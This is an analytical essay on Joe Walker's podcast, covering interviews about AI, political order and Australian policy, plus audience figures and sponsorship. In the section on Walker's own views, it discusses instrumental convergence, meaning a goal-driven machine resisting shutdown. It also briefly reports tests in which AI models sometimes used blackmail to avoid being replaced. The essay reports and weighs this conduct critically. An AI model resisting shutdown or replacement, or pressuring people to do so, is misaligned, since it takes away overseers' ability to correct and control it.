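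Walker asked how OpenAI's incentives would change if it became a public benefit corporation, which can pursue a public mission as well as profit. Summers said such a company could be just as responsible as a charity, and that commercial interests often dominate non-profit hospitals anyway. OpenAI restructured along these lines a year later. Summers had an obvious interest in defending the plan, though his point about hospitals is fair.

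Finally, Walker brought up Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics and expected AI to raise productivity by only about 0.6% over ten years. Summers thought Acemoglu had left out faster science and better decisions, and compared his estimate to IBM's supposed forecast that the world would need five computers. The ten years are far from over, but AI's growing role in research has made the omission look more serious.

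### AGI and political order

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Summers about politics. He is best known for arguing that liberal democracy may be the last stage in the development of political systems, because it satisfies human nature better than its rivals. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, released on 1 August 2025, he said that technology drives history, so political systems can't stop changing until technology does.

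Walker asked Fukuyama to imagine that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given him a private look at a superintelligence, and whether it could design a better political order than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought this unlikely. He said that mathematically minded people mistake their own kind of intelligence for all of intelligence. Political intelligence, he argued, depends on context, because what works in China may fail in India, and what works in one Indian state may fail in the next. He added that the best leaders also draw on experiences that help them understand other people. He also questioned who would agree to give up power if the superintelligence recommended handing it to machines.

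The last point is the strongest, since knowing the best constitution doesn't get anyone to adopt it. The need for context is a weaker objection, because a model trained on an enormous amount of writing may know more about Indian states than any one politician does. Fukuyama returned to the theme that October in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), where he mocked Silicon Valley's worship of people it considers very smart.

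Fukuyama also thinks the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a human's, is ridiculous, since chatbots can already pass and nobody knows whether they feel anything. Walker suggested that this might not matter for politics. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that one of its early models was conscious. If later models persuade millions of people, they may win rights whether or not they have feelings. Fukuyama said "maybe". When asked what politics would look like with millions of people like Lemoine, he refused to predict, comparing the question to asking Thomas Edison about all the future uses of electricity.

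Walker had expected this and tried narrower questions. He asked whether AI would strengthen China's government by giving it tools for propaganda and surveillance, or weaken it because models trained in America carry American ways of thinking. Fukuyama said this was the kind of question he couldn't answer, but he doubted that AI would weaken the government in this way, since Chinese companies would train models on Chinese writing. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) were more willing to think ahead, and considered how AI agents might both worsen and relieve the pressures on democracies.

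Fukuyama said that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, will never be tenable because people get their dignity from doing something useful. Walker replied that people might still have projects but no paid work, if AI could do the work far more cheaply. Fukuyama rejected the premise, saying that human desires have no limit. This doesn't answer Walker, because endless demand for goods and services doesn't mean that anyone will pay a person to provide them. Walker had also noticed a flaw in the hopeful comparison between people without jobs and the old landed gentry, who could live well without working partly because everyone recognised them as masters.

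McAuley's Australian commentary *Public ideas* described Fukuyama as dampening "far-out ideas" about AI's power. That is a fair description of the interview, but not of what Fukuyama wrote soon afterwards. The interview took place some time before it came out, since Fukuyama predicted in it that Donald Trump would drop Elon Musk, and the two fell out publicly that June. In the same month, Fukuyama wrote in *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), which RealClearBooks carried, that he had come to better appreciate the real dangers of AI. An episode of his own podcast, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, is about AI as an existential threat.

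The new worry grew out of a conversation with Walker in which he had called power "the big issue" and asked whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions. He suspected they would. Later in the conversation he explained his theory of delegation. Good armies leave most decisions to junior officers, because the people on the spot know what is happening, and Toyota let any worker on the line stop the whole factory. How much authority people should get depends on their ability, so the economists at the Federal Reserve can have more than airport security staff.

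By that rule, people should give AI more authority as it becomes more able. The rule is safe for a central bank because its economists broadly share its aims, but nobody can yet be as sure that an AI shares people's aims. Fukuyama previewed this material from a memoir he expected to publish within a year or so. He was about right, and by September 2026 he was discussing the book at a recorded London School of Economics event, *In the realm of the last man* (2026).

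### Walker's own views

Walker's questions don't reliably show what he believes. He told Pinker and Deutsch that he would "uncharacteristically play the role of the pessimist", and he often puts an objection to a guest just to hear the answer. Most of his own stated views on AI come from his conversation with Thornton at the end of 2023, when he was going over what he should have asked Pinker and Deutsch.

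Walker wished he had raised instrumental convergence with Pinker. This is the thesis, which he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Walker's examples were self-preservation, gathering resources and developing technology. He added that training might give a model goals its makers can't see.

It would have been a good question, because the argument for instrumental convergence starts from a point Pinker had already made. He had said that a machine's goals are separate from its intelligence, so a clever machine needn't want freedom. But a machine whose only goal is to cure a disease still has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to survive, because it can't cure anything once it is off.

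Pinker said in the dialogue that any useful system has to balance several goals, including not harming people, and this can serve as a reply. A machine that gives enough weight to staying within its instructions would let someone switch it off, even if that meant losing the cure. Jerry Kaplan, commenting on Fukuyama's essay at Persuasion, an online magazine, went further and said that AIs don't "want" anything and can't go rogue in the ordinary sense.

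Pinker's reply is better than Kaplan's. The thesis describes what would be useful to an agent that pursues its goal single-mindedly, and real systems may not be like that. But Pinker's reply still leaves engineers to make the restraint reliable, which is the problem Walker was pointing to. The problem with Kaplan's reply is that a chess program doesn't want anything either, yet it protects its king. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. The researchers had deliberately left them few other options, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible but are little evidence of how common it is.

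Walker's other regret concerned differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Deutsch trusts that open, scientific societies will stay ahead of their enemies by making faster progress. Walker compared this to the saying that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. He objected that attack beats defence. His extreme example was a civilisation that could make black holes and launch them at its neighbours, who would have no defence against them. With weapons like that, one malicious or incompetent person is enough to cause a catastrophe. He thought the principle might be related to entropy, presumably because there are many more ways to wreck a city than to build one.

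Some of Deutsch's remarks in the dialogue work as an answer. When Walker asked him and Pinker whether they could name a technology worth halting or slowing, Pinker suggested research that makes viruses more dangerous. Deutsch agreed that there might be a case for a moratorium, but said that bad actors would ignore it if they stood to gain a military advantage. The more responsible side could therefore lose its lead by pausing. He also argued that a country can be safe without a wall, because nuclear weapons in the hands of open societies deter other kinds of attack and give those societies decades to deal with hostile states.

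Deterrence doesn't work on someone who makes a mistake or doesn't mind dying, and Deutsch admitted that weapons of mass destruction get cheaper over time. Walker's point therefore holds for some technologies, but it isn't a general law. As Kaplan noted, people can use AI to detect attacks as well as to launch them, and a company that finds a flaw in its software before criminals do can fix it for every customer at once. The black hole example shows only that an unstoppable weapon is imaginable. Whether AI favours the attacker probably differs between fields such as computer security and engineered viruses, so anyone arguing for a slowdown has to make the case separately for each.

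When Thornton asked what all this meant for AGI policy, Walker said he didn't have "very formed thoughts on this yet". He was a little firmer about minds. He assumes by default that people are Turing machines, which would mean a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, but he is open to the possibility that biology adds something special. He thought the listeners who mocked Pinker for saying so had missed a deeper point about how consciousness emerges.

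Walker has since said little that amounts to a position on AI. In October 2024 he told Summers that there would "probably be a J-curve for AI", meaning that the results would disappoint before they improved. In 2025 he told Fukuyama that AIs might be our cultural descendants, and that it was "now strikingly plausible" that AGI could arrive by the end of the decade. He seems never to have given a more specific timeline or published his own p(doom).

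## Australian public policy, audience and funding since 2024

Walker's interview with Ken Henry, the former Treasury head, was his most downloaded episode of 2023 by his own figures, followed by the Kahneman interview. Henry had helped Australia avoid a recession in the financial crisis. Walker had read so much about him that he asked whether being colour-blind had been a problem, and Henry told him he was "too well briefed". In its older brochure for advertisers, the podcast quotes Dan McKinlay, a research scientist who got five people from very different backgrounds to gush about what is almost certainly the Henry episode, which he calls Walker's "least fancy".

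Walker didn't publish another interview on Australian policy until January 2025. A federal election was coming and he was planning to move to the United States, so he thought a series of policy interviews could be his "parting gift to Australia", as Walker (2025) put it in *2025 Retrospective*. Zac Gross, a macroeconomist at Monash University and a long-time listener, interviewed him for the retrospective, and Walker told him that money had nothing to do with the decision. He postponed the move, and he kept covering Australian subjects because he couldn't think of anyone else holding such conversations.

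### The live policy series

The seven interviews came out between 31 January and 1 May 2025. Walker recorded them in front of audiences, mostly in Sydney, at events he called policy salons.

Much of the series was about why Australia is comparatively well run. Walker discussed this with the economists Richard Holden and Steven Hamilton in terms of state capacity, a government's ability to achieve its goals. Political scientists usually divide state capacity into raising taxes, running a competent bureaucracy and getting people to comply. Walker thinks Australia does well on all three but stands out on compliance. He calls Australians' faith in government and their obedience to impersonal authority the "dark matter" of the country's success. His interview with Judith Brett fits this view. Brett, a politics professor, wrote the standard history of Australia's electoral system. Australia is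 the only English-speaking democracy that requires people both to vote and to rank the candidates.

The causation could also run the other way, since people may trust their government because it has usually worked. Gross had a different objection, that interviews with people who ran Australia can't show what Australia has that France or Britain lacks. He gave the example of America's professional basketball league, where he said shorter players perform slightly better than taller ones. The likely reason is that a short man gets into the league only if he is exceptionally skilled, so anyone who studied only the league might conclude that height doesn't help. Walker called the objection "a really fair criticism" and added that he and Peter Bowers had compared Australia with other rich countries in a review of the research on state capacity.

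Gross also pointed out that deference has a downside. Australians left planning to architects and urban planners and, in his view, took decades to notice that the planners were helping to cause a housing shortage.

Walker's biggest change of mind that year was about housing. In 2019 he had argued with Gross on Twitter over whether Australian house prices were a bubble. He opened his interview with Peter Tulip, chief economist at the Centre for Independent Studies, by admitting that his 2019 forecast had been wrong. He then asked how long new building would take to bring prices in Sydney and Melbourne down by 30 to 40% if governments scrapped every planning restriction Tulip objected to. Tulip said 10 to 20 years.

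The answer came from a rule of thumb that 1% more housing lowers prices by about 2.5%. By that rule, lowering prices by 30 to 40% takes roughly 12 to 16% more homes than there would otherwise have been. If the reforms let the two cities add 1% to their housing every year on top of normal building, reaching that total would take 12 to 16 years.

Walker called this "a huge red-pill moment" and made it the highlight of *Eight Things I Learned*, the solo episode that closed the series. He still wants more homes, but he no longer thinks deregulation can solve the problem quickly and doubts Australia will solve it in his lifetime. Gross replied on Tulip's behalf that if a policy has a weak effect, governments should pursue it harder. The two positions are compatible, because if a reform takes 15 years to work, that is a reason to start now. Walker's pessimism also depends on what counts as a solution.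 If prices stayed flat while wages rose 3% a year, homes would be 30% cheaper relative to wages after 12 years.

Walker learned from Abul Rizvi, who managed the migration programme from 1995 to 2007, that the 2001 changes, which greatly increased skilled migration, were mainly meant to slow the ageing of the population. He isn't sure ageing matters as much as people say. Gross noted that migration can slow ageing but can't reverse it, because migrants get older too.

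Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, argued that the United States won't fight China for dominance in Asia. Walker seems to have accepted much of this. By December he thought AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines, was overrated because the Americans probably wouldn't keep their promise. Asked about nuclear weapons for democracies such as Australia and Japan, he said the idea was "becoming less overrated", since America's promise to defend its allies with its own weapons was losing credibility. He wants Australia to fix housing and productivity while it still has time, because he thinks a country without a powerful protector needs a strong economy.

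The other two guests were Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, on inequality, and Henry again, on why the era of economic reform ended. Henry worries that congestion in big cities may outweigh the benefits of having so many people and firms close together. Walker doubted this, because people in dense districts often walk or cycle and a city can build more transport. He didn't press the point on stage because, he told Gross, a live event leaves too little time. That is a drawback for an interviewer who puts so much weight on follow-up questions.

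### Productivity, tax and cabinet

Greg Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised the same worry about congestion in August, when he and Michael Brennan appeared on the podcast to discuss Australia's weak productivity growth. Walker again did not challenge it, this time because he didn't have the evidence. He had gone into the interview with a question left over from the one with Tulip, which was how much a more efficient building industry would help if planning reform could have only a limited effect.

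In November he interviewed Peter Costello, the Treasurer who introduced Australia's Goods and Services Tax (GST) in 2000. According to the show's feed, they discussed why Costello sometimes hid revenue estimates even from the prime minister. Gross thought this clashed with Henry's view that reformers need openness to win public trust. Walker said openness and secrecy belonged at different stages. An official review had publicly raised the idea of a broad consumption tax in 1975, so Australians had 25 years to get used to it, but the details of a specific proposal had to stay secret until the government was ready to defend them. This explanation is sensible for the GST, but it is less useful to a government that needs to introduce a reform quickly.

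Glyn Davis and Terry Moran, both former heads of the prime minister's department, explained in December how cabinet works. While preparing for the interview, Walker became enthusiastic about the *Cabinet Handbook*, the government's public guide to its own procedures. Neither the constitution nor any statute sets out the prime minister's job, and Walker learned from the handbook that much of the prime minister's power comes from chairing cabinet. The prime minister can stop ministers from deciding a matter by keeping it off the agenda, or can settle it in a small committee before the full cabinet sees it.

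### Plans for 2026, and what followed

Walker told Gross that he wanted to publish every week or two in 2026, but that editing was slowing him down. He was spending one to two weeks on each episode after recording it, and had tried between five and ten editors without finding one he could both trust and afford. He also hoped to interview Paul Keating, the former prime minister, whose office had been turning him down for years, and to cover Australian policy alongside his older mix of science and ideas.

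Little of this had happened by November. The show released nothing for four and a half months. Then, in one week of May, it released three long interviews on immigration that Walker had recorded in February and March. Moon.fm lists nine interviews published between January and 4 November, the date of the latest one on its list. All nine concern Australia, and the list includes no interview with Keating.

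The immigration series also featured Martin Parkinson, who led the government's 2023 migration review. He argued that Australia now has something close to a guest-worker system, which voters never chose. The country has roughly 2.3 million people who may work there but hold neither citizenship nor permanent residency. Mark Cully, a former chief economist at the immigration department, covered the history of migration to Australia, including the roughly 3.5 million migrants whose fares were subsidised. Mike Pezzullo, who ran the Department of Home Affairs until 2023, said that the diversity of Australia's migrants was unplanned, a happy accident of who wanted to move. He and Walker also discussed whether Australia should want a bigger population for defence reasons. Roggeveen discussed the Pezzullo interview in an article, which Walker linked to in *Weekend reading selected links 134*.

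In June Walker talked to Danielle Wood about how Australia could benefit from AI. Wood chairs the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. She thinks the main task is to get people and firms using AI, and that Australia shouldn't copy the European Union's AI Act.

In August, Walker began a series on whether Australia should build a large industry supplying compute, the processing power that AI needs. In *Compute in Australia*, he had in mind data centres that might each use as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. He asked Tim Nelson, an energy economist, what it would take to reach 10 to 15 gigawatts by 2030. Using 10 gigawatts continuously for a year would take about 88 terawatt-hours, nearly half of what the eastern grid now supplies. Nelson and Walker considered whether the best place to train AI might be in the outback, off the grid.

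Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the strategic case. She and Walker discussed why a country gains more leverage by hosting the training of AI models than by hosting their everyday use, and whether it might also gain some influence over AI safety. The economic case is more doubtful. After hearing the series' first guest, the minister Andrew Charlton, Gross argued in *Data centre barter* that a data centre may do little for the local economy, since most of its value lies in imported chips and it employs few people. In November, Walker interviewed a sceptic, the short seller John Hempton, in an episode whose title described AI as "the Worst Business in the World".

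### Episodes by subject

The table below counts only interviews that Walker conducted, each under one main subject based on its title and description. It leaves out five episodes: *Eight Things I Learned*, Matuschak's film, the two retrospectives and the announcement of the compute series. The episode lists come from Metacast for 2023 and 2024, the podcast directory CastFox for 2025, and moon.fm for 2026.

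| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian policy, apart from AI | 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| AI in Australia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AI generally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons and war | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 14 | 9 |

A few of these placements are judgement calls. Hugh White is under war and Roggeveen under Australian policy, though both discussed both subjects. The 2024 numbering skips episode 156, probably because Walker released his interview with Eugene Fama late rather than because an episode is missing. That interview came out as number 161, but the web address of its transcript ends in 156.

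Gross asked why the podcast had covered so little AI in 2025, when Walker had said two years earlier that he wanted to do more. Walker said he picks subjects where he can add something others wouldn't. In 2023 he thought people were neglecting AI, but by 2025 every podcast was covering it. He also said he would need three or four weeks to prepare for an interview with the head of an AI lab. He had come to doubt that larger language models would lead to AGI, though he called himself "a complete rank amateur" on the question. He said he would be "very surprised" if AGI arrived by the end of the decade, and that even then it would spread slowly through the economy. This is his clearest forecast, and it is much more sceptical than his remark to Fukuyama earlier that year.

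Five of his next nine interviews were about AI. He may have changed his mind again, but the shift also fits his rule for picking subjects, because few people were doing long interviews about Australian data centres.

### The audience

The show's own figures suggest that its audience per episode has shrunk. In an older brochure, the Joe Walker Podcast claimed an average of 63,482 listens or views per episode in 2024, up 83% on the year before. In its current brochure, it claims an average of 35,016 over the past 24 months, 45% lower. But the periods differ, and with only six interviews in 2024, one hit could raise that year's average a lot. The Taleb episode spread widely on X, partly because people argued over his comments about negative probabilities. The figures also combine audio downloads with video views, and X counts a view after about two seconds.

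Over the same period the American share of the audience fell from 28.5% to 18%, while the Australian share rose slightly, from 33.5% to 36%. If those shares apply to the averages, Australian plays per episode also fell, from about 21,000 to 12,600. Walker may have lost foreign listeners by turning to Australian policy, without gaining enough Australians to replace them. CastFox, an outside source, estimates 15,000 to 50,000 listeners per episode, which is consistent with the newer overall average but is based on a single chart position.

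The most popular episode of 2025 was an interview with Barry Marshall, who shared a Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. It had nothing to do with policy, and it had been in the bottom half until Steven Pinker and others recommended it on Twitter. The episode with White came second, and the one with Kaplan and Brennan third.

Walker tells advertisers that he reaches influential people, citing a late 2024 survey with 228 responses. Of the respondents, 13.8% worked in government and 24.1% controlled a budget of more than $1 million at work. Walker presents these figures in his brochures as facts about "the audience", but the second represents about 55 people, and keen listeners are more likely to choose to answer a survey. The survey also came before the policy series, so it can't show who listens now.

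There is better evidence that some powerful people listen. Leigh has called the show the best Australian podcast for anyone who appreciates depth, and Charlton says he has "long been a fan". Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, called Walker the smartest 30-year-old he had ever met. However, these all come from the show's own selection of endorsements, and both ministers have been guests.

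### Sponsors and independence

Walker has had support from grants, listeners' contributions, sponsors and, since the second half of 2025, the foundation of Bill Manos, a long-time listener. He told Gross that this suited him better than a partnership with a university or the ABC, the public broadcaster, because he was "pathologically independent" and disliked even the thought of someone editing his opinions.

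Several sponsors come from effective altruism or work closely with it. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, had sponsored the show for four years by early 2025, and 23% of the survey's respondents said they had donated to GiveWell. The others are Effective Altruism Australia and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. The commercial sponsors include the digital healthcare company Eucalyptus, the security software company Vanta, and Math Academy, which Walker advertised in *Behind the scenes with Andy Matuschak*.

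Walker reads the advertisements himself and says he is fussy about whom he promotes, so he probably thinks well of these organisations, but he doesn't necessarily share their views. In the year after he listed 80,000 Hours as a sponsor, he did one interview on AI and said that people were overrating the chance of AGI arriving soon.

Walker has a closer tie to e61, an economic research institute that sponsors him. In 2026 he wrote an essay with two of its staff on Australia's opportunity in data centres, and his advertisements for e61 invite listeners to read it. Brennan, his guest on productivity, runs the institute. Charlton co-founded it but is no longer involved, as Walker disclosed in *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI*. None of this shows that e61 influenced his questions, and the institute is non-partisan and does not sell data centres. But Walker had already contributed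 to the debate, in an essay written with a sponsor's staff, before he began the compute series.
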